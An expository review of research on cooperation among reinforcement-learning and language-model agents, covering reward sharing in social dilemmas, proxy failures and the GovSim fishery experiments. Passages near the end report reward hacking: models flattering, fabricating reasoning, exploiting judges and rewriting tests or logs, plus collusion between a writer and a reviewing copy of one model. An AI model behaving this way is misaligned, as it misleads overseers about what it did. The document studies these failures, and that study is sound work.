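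Larger groups may have to share much more of their rewards. Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can either take 1 for itself or give the others 3, divided equally among them. For giving to be worthwhile, a player must weight each other player's reward at least 1/3 as much as its own, whatever the group's size. Because a larger group has more players to weight, the share of its own reward that a player can keep falls from 3/4 with two players to 1/4 with ten and 3% with a hundred.

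This changes if each player affects only one neighbour. Willis and colleagues show that players in a group of any size can then keep 3/4 of their rewards, as long as each gives the remaining quarter to the player whose cooperation benefits it. A designer who knows which players affect each other can therefore require much less sharing.

Such contracts work only if the players can make binding agreements and all value the reward equally. Sharing rewards also doesn't solve coordination problems. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, three players do best as a group if exactly two of them cooperate. Equal sharing can make each of the three ways of doing this an equilibrium, but the players still have to work out who should defect.

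### Dilemmas that take many steps

In these games, a player cooperates or defects in a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argue that real cooperation takes many moves and comes in degrees, and that agents have to learn it. They classify an agent's policy, meaning its whole way of behaving, as cooperative or defecting. They call a game with many steps a sequential social dilemma if its cooperative and defecting policies, played against each other, produce average payoffs like those of a one-move dilemma.

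In Gathering, one of the games Leibo and colleagues used, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. The researchers trained selfish agents for 40 million steps, and the agents fired more when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for longer.

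In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both receive a reward if they are both nearby when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more often when a joint catch earned a larger reward or when the area that counted as nearby was larger. Both games have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma when each policy is treated as a single move. Yet Leibo and colleagues report that a change that promotes cooperation in one game can discourage it in the other. Whether learning agents come to cooperate therefore depends on more than the table of payoffs.

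Two later games have become standard tests. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, describe versions for five agents, again with apples worth 1 each:

- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. The chance at each step is 5% with three or more neighbouring apples, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. An agent that eats the last apple in an area gains 1 and ends all growth there.
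- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, which is some distance from the apple field. The water starts out too dirty for any apples to grow. An agent that goes to clean it can't pick apples in the meantime, and the others can eat whatever grows.

In both games an agent can fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Selfish actions bring immediate reward, while the damage builds up over time and falls mostly on others. A learning agent therefore has little reason to hold back, and it may not connect the bare field with something it did hundreds of steps earlier.

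Selfish learners do badly in both games. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 selfish agents, drawing five at a time to play. At first the agents fined one another so often that their rewards were negative. They learned to stop fining but didn't learn to cooperate, and in Cleanup their total reward ended at about zero.

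Group size also matters. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained selfish agents on a similar harvesting game, starting with one agent and adding others one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven ate them all and none grew back, because each agent bore too small a share of the harm from overharvesting.

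### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

Several experiments between 2017 and 2020 tested agents that care about one another. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the reward

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward,

where α = 0.5 has the same effect as w = 1. In their basic game, two agents get 2 each if both hunt the stag, and an agent that forages always gets 1. They varied the loss from hunting alone.

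Suppose that loss is 4. A selfish agent should hunt only if it is at least 83% sure that its partner will. An agent with α = 0.5 needs to be only 42% sure, because its reward also counts its partner's loss from hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, as either agent becomes more prosocial, a wider range of starting beliefs leads both to hunt. If even one agent is prosocial enough, hunting is the only outcome they can learn from uncertain beliefs. In their simulations of this game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

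The result weakened in larger groups. With five agents, making one prosocial helped a great deal if that agent was at the centre of a star-shaped network and the others interacted only with it, but helped little when all five interacted with one another.

Prosociality failed altogether in the weak-link game. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, the lowest effort determines how well the project goes, and each agent's effort reduces its own reward. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the reward for success was high. An agent that works harder than the least active member lowers its own reward without helping anyone, so caring about the others gives it no reason to raise its effort first. As in the climbing game, the best outcome requires several agents to change their actions together.

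Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested pairs of agents in games with many steps, including a version of Pong that the agents learned from pixels. Prosocial rewards usually helped, but the effect depended on which outcomes agents were likely to reach while exploring. In one game, a plant is worth 1 to an agent that picks it young, and 2 to both agents if one waits until it ripens. Making a single agent prosocial helped in this game, because even random play often led to ripe plants. Doing so helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest agent, because two inexperienced agents rarely met the stag at the same time.

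### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of inequality, based on a model from behavioural economics:

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead).

The first penalty is a simple model of envy and the second of guilt. Hughes and colleagues smoothed rewards over recent steps to compare agents that earn them at different moments. They got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt.

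For an agent that is ahead of everyone, guilt works like a mixed reward with a small positive w. Envy does the reverse, since an agent that is behind gains when the others lose. Envy still helped the group, though in a different game from guilt.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two agents regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the total reward was high. Envy did not improve results, because fining an agent for not cleaning doesn't make cleaning more attractive to learn.

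In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the ones that took too much, and they learned to take less. However, the fines used up much of the group's gain from having more apples.

Hughes and colleagues then delayed the guilt and envy penalties, and the benefits disappeared. This suggests that the penalties work partly as an early warning, because they reach the agent when it takes too much, long before the apples run out. Inequality is a local, short-term proxy that can serve a long-term aim. Unlike potential-based hints, though, the penalties change the game itself, so they are not guaranteed to help in a new setting. The opposite results in Cleanup and Harvest are good reason for caution.

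### Aiming for a distribution

McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, a concept from psychology for how people want rewards divided between themselves and others. They expressed it as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0°, the agent wants everything for itself. At 45°, it wants an equal division, and at 90° it wants everything to go to the others. The agent learned from

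own reward − k × |target angle − actual angle|,

where k sets the strength of the preference. Some populations had a single target angle, while in others the agents' targets varied around an average. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches.

| Population | Average target | Total reward in HarvestPatch | Total reward in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | −10 |
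| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Agents with a target of 45° did barely better than selfish agents. One likely reason is that the angle depends only on how the rewards are divided, so agents can come close to the target by all earning equally little.

In Cleanup, the mixed population with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. McKee and colleagues see this as evidence for the value of diversity. But the two populations differ in average target as well as in diversity, so the figures don't show which difference mattered. When both types of population averaged 45°, the gap in earnings was small compared with the variation between runs. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists did best.

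Even when the total reward was high, a small proportion of the agents in uniform altruistic populations received most of it. McKee and colleagues describe a related problem in groups that share rewards, where some agents do all the work for the common good and keep doing it regardless of how the group's make-up changes.

### When full sharing isn't best

In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) studied agents that learn a common task but also have their own preferences about how to do it. Each agent's reward is a weighted combination of the two. They prove that the agents can reach an equilibrium with the best possible result on the shared task, even if the agents' preferences don't fully agree with it. The drivers are a simple example, since they need a weight of only 0.07 to keep to the best split.

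An example in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that individual preferences can even improve on common ones. Two agents choose positions on a line, and the team does best when they are a certain distance apart and centred on zero. To guide their learning, the agents also get rewards for moving towards +1 and towards −1. If both agents weight these two rewards in the same way, they end up 0.5 apart whatever the weights, and the team scores at most −1.5625. With suitable weights for each agent, the team scores −1.5. If the agents swap those weights, they stay at zero and the team scores −1.75. So different preferences help only when they suit what each agent contributes.

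This example was built to show an improvement, and the improvement is just 4%. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly divides preferences into a fixed one for the team and individual ones that the agents learn.

### Measuring the threshold with seven agents

In 2025, Willis and colleagues tested partial sharing directly with seven agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, versions of the two standard games from a test suite called Melting Pot. The agents first learned to play selfishly. The researchers then increased the sharing in steps and trained the agents for another 18 million moves at each step. This was a hard test because the agents had to unlearn their selfish habits.

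| Weight on each other agent | Share kept | Total reward in Commons Harvest | Total reward in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 524 | 4,289 |

Allowing for chance variation, Willis and colleagues place the threshold between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. These weights are several times the drivers' 0.07. They depend on how hard cooperation is to learn as well as on the payoffs. When the researchers started with agents that had only ever played alone, these also learned to cooperate with somewhat less sharing, though more slowly.

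In both games, agents trained at the threshold did better than agents trained with the full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger personal stake makes it easier for an agent to see what its own actions achieve and reduces laziness. This is plausible, but they had only five runs per setting, and in the runs that started from selfish agents, the totals for weights above the threshold weren't significantly worse than the best result.

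Sharing also changed how agents divided the work. Before sharing, three agents in one Clean Up group cleaned the river at the start, left to eat once apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. Afterwards, one of the three cleaned full-time, picking no apples and relying on its share of what the others picked.

In Commons Harvest, even seven agents with a full team reward together collected less than a single agent did alone. They would all have been better off if one of them had harvested the way the single agent did while the other six waited in a corner. The agents had the right shared objective and an incentive to serve it, but they couldn't learn to coordinate well enough.

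A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, because even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the mushrooms that reward everyone. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give a reward of 1 to the eater, or green ones, which give a reward of 2 divided among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow. An agent that eats green ones gets less at first but benefits later, when the others eat the green mushrooms that have grown.

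With ordinary training, the agents ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones came many steps later. They learned to eat green mushrooms when they began alone, where a green mushroom is worth the full 2, and other agents joined gradually. Sharing rewards, which gave each agent a stake in the others' results, did not help and slightly lowered the total. The agents still needed a better way to learn about distant consequences, even when they had reason to care about one another.

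The 2025 results support the earlier finding that selfish learners fail in these games and that some concern for others can correct this. They also suggest that agents can keep a substantial share of self-interest without harming the group. More such tests should now be practical because Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt a set of sequential social dilemmas to run much more efficiently and checked that the games' payoffs have the structure of a dilemma.

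### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can adapt to one another's habits, so good results within a group may not carry over to unfamiliar agents. Hughes and colleagues object to training on a group reward for this reason. Their guilty agents were easy to exploit and cooperated only when the whole group was guilty. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a prosocial agent should play selfishly if its partner won't learn to hunt.

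In a small test, Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative agents from one training run with selfish agents from another, in every possible proportion. In Commons Harvest, the group earned more in total with each additional cooperator, but an individual agent earned more by behaving selfishly, however many of the others cooperated. The cooperative agents had learned under a sharing contract, and without one they did worse than the selfish agents.

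In Clean Up, a single cooperator achieved little, because at least two agents have to clean at the same time to reduce the pollution. A cooperative agent may therefore have almost no effect in a group of strangers, even if none of them is trying to exploit it.

McKee and colleagues drew their groups from a population of 30 so that agents would meet a range of partners. They report that agents from mixed populations developed more general policies. Three years later, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the link between varied preferences and success with new partners as under-explored. Guo and colleagues note that Melting Pot includes tests with unfamiliar partners, but Willis and colleagues used its games mainly to study agents that had trained together.

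The work on learned reciprocity suggests that agents could deal with strangers by adjusting to them during the game. An agent with a fixed weight w lacks this safeguard, because it values its partner's reward equally whether the partner cooperates or exploits it.

### The sum of rewards as the group aim

These experiments have a more serious limitation as tests of Goodhart's law. Researchers almost always judge a group by the total of its members' rewards, and shared rewards give the agents a reason to raise that same total. The apples are the group's aim, and the agents count them without error. The experiments can therefore show whether agents will cooperate on a correct measure, but not what happens if the measure is wrong.

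Hughes and colleagues also recorded how equal the rewards were, because they held that no single number describes how well such a group is doing. In McKee and colleagues' experiments, the uniform altruists earned a high total reward, but it was unequally distributed. If the group's aim includes fairness, their total reward was a flawed proxy for it.

A direct test would train a team on a flawed shared reward and score it on a separate true objective. The road network shows what such a test could find. Suppose each driver tries to minimise their own travel time plus w times either the other drivers' total travel time or the reading from the traffic counters on the two long roads. The drivers start from the selfish pattern and switch routes one at a time until nobody gains by switching.

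| Weight, w | Total time when drivers share the true measure | Total time when drivers share the counter reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 552 | 552 |
| 0.05 | 524 | 552 |
| 0.1 | 498 | 552 |
| 0.25 | 498 | 658 |
| 0.5 | 498 | 816 |

When the shared objective uses the true measure, giving it more weight helps until the drivers reach the best split, and further weight does no harm. When it uses the counters, a small weight changes nothing and a larger one makes everyone slower. Self-interest protects the drivers at first, because the shortcut becomes so crowded that they resist using it until the counters matter a great deal to them. The counter reading falls from 208 to 0, so an experimenter who looked only at the counters would conclude that sharing had worked.

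A search found no reinforcement-learning experiments that train a team on a wrong shared reward and score it on a separate true one. The closest match was *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which studies how learning agents exploit flawed rewards. It pairs each of nine proxy rewards with a true reward and varies the agents' capability through model size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

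In one of its examples, cars merge onto a motorway, and both rewards seem at first to be higher when traffic moves fast. The experiments are about how capable an agent is, and they don't vary how much the members of a team care about a common reward. It is reasonable to expect a team that shares a flawed reward to get worse as its members become more capable, since a well-coordinated team acts much like one strong optimiser, but this is still a prediction. Mixed rewards might slow the decline, as they do for the drivers, but they might not.

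Studies of language models come closer to the missing experiment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), teams of agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including one that was deliberately faulty.

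## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The designer of a team of language-model agents can put the same written objective in every agent's instructions. Hammond and colleagues point out that people rarely share a goal so exactly. Two teammates both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point. The written objective can be vague, though, and the agents may follow habits from training instead.

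Language models can also discuss a plan before they act, which the agents in the apple-picking games couldn't do. A team often consists of several copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues suggest that copies may find it easier to predict one another. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them poor at checking each other's work. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its programs. If an independent reviewer misses one in five of these mistakes, 2% of all the programs get through with a mistake, compared with 9% if the reviewer is a copy of the model that misses nine in ten.

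### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of such groups by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The examples in the table come from the roads and shops discussed earlier.

| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Drivers who all want the lowest total time toss coins and split four-two |
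| Conflict | Different | Yes | Drivers who want short trips crowd onto the shortcut |
| Collusion | Competing | No | Two shops both keep their prices high |

Agents have "the same goal" here if they rank all outcomes in the same order, so two agents that each want the only prize for themselves have different goals. "Conflict" covers any outcome that the agents could have made better for some of them without making it worse for others, which includes overfishing as well as war.

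Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents may do more to undermine that outcome.

Researchers found a case of miscoordination in a driving test. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which in this test tell drivers to move left. A separate model described each road scene to both copies. Both had learned to clear the way, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each trained driver followed its own convention correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed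 the problem.

### Teams that fail at a common task

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 records of language-model teams built with seven popular frameworks. The members of each team all worked on the same task. The researchers read 150 records closely and identified fourteen kinds of failure, which they sorted into three groups. They then used a language model to label the full collection.

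| Group of failures | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Faults in how people specified and set up the team | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Agents failed to work together, for example by ignoring each other's input | 32.3% |
| Task verification | Agents checked the result badly or not at all | 23.5% |

"Misalignment" in the table is what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, not a difference in goals. It accounts for nearly a third of the failures, and poor checking for almost a quarter. So more than half of the failures arose in how the agents worked together or checked their results, even though they had a common task.

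These shares are rough, because Cemri and colleagues give different ones elsewhere in the same paper and a language model did most of the labelling. Its labels matched those of experts with 94% accuracy. But *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating such teams, found that language-model judges can give different causes for the same failure even when they get identical material and definitions.

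Cemri and colleagues also tried some repairs that left the objective unchanged. Adding a verification step raised success by 15.6%, and defining the agents' roles more clearly raised it by 9.4%.

Studies from 2026 find much the same weaknesses. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to consult a stronger model, used Cemri and colleagues' list to classify the errors in its failed runs. The most common were ignoring another agent's input and verifying results incorrectly. On a test of repairing real software, agents were especially likely to ignore advice when they hadn't chosen when to get it.

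*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted the failures of teams of copies of one model by theme. In 109 cases, an agent moved without first confirming the layout of a puzzle with its partner. In another 64, agents stated wrong counts without confirming them. These agents could talk as much as they needed to, but they didn't notice that they had something to ask.

Communication also doesn't help if agents don't change their minds. According to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the main problem is often that a team fails to correct a mistake. Agents receive a correction or new evidence and then repeat their old answer. Better evidence reduced failures, while changes to the team's structure mostly changed how it failed.

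Agents can also correct each other too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of forecasters in which criticism from the others suppressed a correct minority view. In another of its cases, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but they show local proxies replacing accuracy inside a team, with agents relying on agreement in the first case and on another agent's confidence in the second.

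*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail through incompetence from those that fail while competently pursuing their own goals. Nearly all the failures above look like incompetence. These teams weren't optimising anything very hard, which is some comfort to anyone worried about Goodhart's law, but it also means their failures are little guide to what a competent team would do with a flawed score.

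### Teams and scorers

A competent team could get a high score without doing what people want, because a scorer throws information away. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards, describes scoring as compressing the many things people care about, such as truth, tone and safety, into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may then get the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, stronger optimisation favours it.

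The survey orders such exploits by what the model acts on. At the mildest level, a model pads its answers or flatters the reader. At the next level, it invents reasoning to support a guessed answer. Above that, it exploits the judge's biases, and at the highest level it rewrites the tests or logs that people use to see what it did.

The problem remains when another model is the judge, because the reward then has the same blind spots as the judge. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its judge may come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. Their survey mostly concerns single models, but a team in which one copy of a model writes and another reviews could share blind spots from the start.

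Hammond and colleagues' classification doesn't quite cover these cases, because it reserves "collusion" for settings where people want competition. *Colosseum* (2026) uses the word more widely, to audit multi-agent systems built to cooperate. The wider use makes sense because even when a writer and a reviewer share a task, the arrangement only works if the reviewer is willing to reject the writer's work.

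### A shared fishery

Most language-model experiments on conflict use some version of the tragedy of the commons. The best known is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The models they tested are now old, but later studies build on the design.

Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. A run lasts twelve months, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics. Each agent's reward is its own catch. Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation.

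If everyone takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully each month, and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If everyone takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third month, with a total catch of 32 tons each.

A selfish agent therefore has good reason to hold back if the others do. When the other four take 10 tons each, it can take the remaining 60 at once, but it would get twice as much from a year of restraint. If it expects the others to take 20 tons each, it has little reason to leave any fish. Mutual trust matters here much as it did for the drivers who met every morning.

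Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions.

| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months, out of 15 | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0–1.8 |

Most of the weaker models exhausted the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues think these models couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. When asked to choose a catch without a group, even the best models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer. This correlation fits the explanation but can't establish it, because stronger models tend to be better at everything.

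When Piatti and colleagues then prevented the four most successful models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. When the agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below the sustainable level, and more than half of what they said was negotiation.

They also tested how one selfish member affects a group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a custom before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15, and average catches fell by almost half. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The newcomer also hadn't seen the group's history, so its selfish instructions may not explain the whole drop.

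GovSim's best-known result came from telling each agent, in one added sentence, that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. This applies an idea from moral philosophy, that one can judge an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent caught 29 more units. But the sentence also included the sustainable amount, which many of the agents couldn't work out for themselves. Like the ten agents who learned that their threshold was 50, they may have been helped more by the number than by the moral reasoning.

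### The same lake with other models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment, with only three runs for most settings. The models from the original study succeeded or failed as they had before. Among the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 managed the lake almost perfectly without the extra sentence. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence, but managed it perfectly when the sentence was included.

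Curvo and colleagues then mixed these two models in one group.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents took less once the others had explained the danger, but the agents could talk only after the first catch. If one agent takes 20 tons and four take 10, the lake still grows back to 80 tons, but if four take 20 and one takes 10, it grows back to only 20. Letting the agents talk before they fish might therefore have helped more than any moral appeal, though Curvo and colleagues didn't test this. Even a majority of cooperative agents isn't always enough, since groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

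In a mathematically identical variation, agents had to remove trash from a shared house instead of taking fish from a lake. Of the eleven models that played both versions, three survived every fishing run and eight survived every trash run. Some groups in the trash version discussed a rota, which no group did in the fishing version. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed the way people share household chores. Whatever the reason, a model's success in the fishing version is a poor guide to how it will treat a shared problem described differently.

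### Laws that agents write for themselves

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, rebuilt the fishery for eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this version, each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive. An agent that fell short could draw on its savings, but starved once they ran out. In some runs, the agents could also propose laws, written as short computer programs. A checker tested each program on a copy of the game, and the agents voted on it. Laws that passed took effect automatically, so the agents didn't have to trust each other to obey them.

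Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved. Each arrangement had 40 runs.

| Arrangement | Successes with plenty of fish | With just enough | With too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Laws by majority vote | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Majority vote and extended reasoning | – | – | 11 |
| One agent decides on the laws | – | – | 6 |
| Majority vote and a common reserve of 100 units | – | – | 11 |

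When fish were plentiful, laws seemed to help, but the improvement isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The rules differ too much from GovSim's to show whether the newer models manage fishing better than GPT-4o did. They clearly didn't solve the problem, though, because even with plenty of fish and free discussion, someone starved or the lake collapsed in almost half of the runs without laws.

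In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round, just enough for four agents. The agents recognised that this could not feed them all and often proposed laws to exile members, but they almost always voted them down. Of the 118 proposals that named the members to be exiled, 91 would have removed two or more, and only one of those 91 passed. It exiled four agents, including its author, and three of the four voted for it. The run in which it passed was the only one of the 40 under ordinary majority voting in which nobody starved.

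The measure of success is also incomplete because it doesn't count exile as a loss. A group that exiled four members in the first round could still count as a success. Extended reasoning and the common reserve each produced 11 successes, but every success with extended reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five. The two arrangements look equally good if only the scores are compared. Rehm points out this difference and records exile separately.

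Rehm notes that the benefit of extended reasoning goes against earlier reports that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. The laws may explain the difference. A reasoning agent that can only choose its own catch may find ways to justify taking more, while one that can propose laws can also use its reasoning to propose a binding limit. This is a guess, because Rehm didn't test extended reasoning without laws.

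### What a sentence about the common good can do

To see what influences the agents' votes, Rehm collected 5,760 votes on one law that would permanently remove a named agent. Rehm varied how scarce the fish were, whether the law removed the voter or another agent, and which short note, if any, came at the end of the prompt. One note was about a duty to the community and another was an instruction to act in one's own interest, so the experiment comes close to comparing a group objective with an individual one.

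When there were too few fish and agents had no note, they accepted their own removal in 34% of votes. The one-sentence note about duty raised this to 91%, and the one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Few other changes in these experiments had so large an effect.

However, averaged over all levels of scarcity, the note about duty raised agents' willingness to be removed by about 36 percentage points and their willingness to remove someone else by only 6. A lake that can feed four agents gets the same relief whichever of the five leaves, so the agents seem to have taken on the role of someone who makes sacrifices rather than simply pursued the group's survival. These were also single votes on a fixed law, and Rehm didn't play whole games with the notes in place, so the votes don't show how many more groups would have survived.

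The information shown on the ballot affected votes about as much as any appeal did. In a separate test, Rehm took a law from one of the games and changed when its removal clause would take effect. When the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, 8.3% voted for the law. When the removal would come in a later round and the preview showed no effect yet, 54.7% did. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their own words, so they had understood the law. Giving voters the law's full program code lowered support in both cases, but the gap remained. A designer can therefore change what a group decides without changing its objective, and could do so by accident.

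Procedural requirements also had a strong effect on votes to remove another agent. A note that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning cut support by 28 points, while telling voters that the removed agent would die cut it by only 10.

A prompt about the common good is easy to add, and these results suggest it can work when the agents know what the group needs and are able to do it. But a prompt can't make up for a shortage of fish, as the reserve did. Under fatal scarcity, the reserve was the only change that let groups keep all five members alive in a fair number of runs, though still only a quarter of them. It didn't require changing the agents' motives, but the agents had to pass laws to share it out.

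A prompt also guides the agents only until they read something that contradicts it. When agents read web pages, e-mails and one another's messages, the designer doesn't control all the text they see. The greedy newcomer in GovSim differed from the other agents only in its instructions and late arrival, yet it caused some groups to collapse that would otherwise have lasted.

Rewards can work against a prompt for much longer, because each round of training strengthens the rewarded behaviour. For example, El and Zou's models mostly became somewhat more misleading as they learned from an audience's choices, although they were still instructed to stay faithful to the source.
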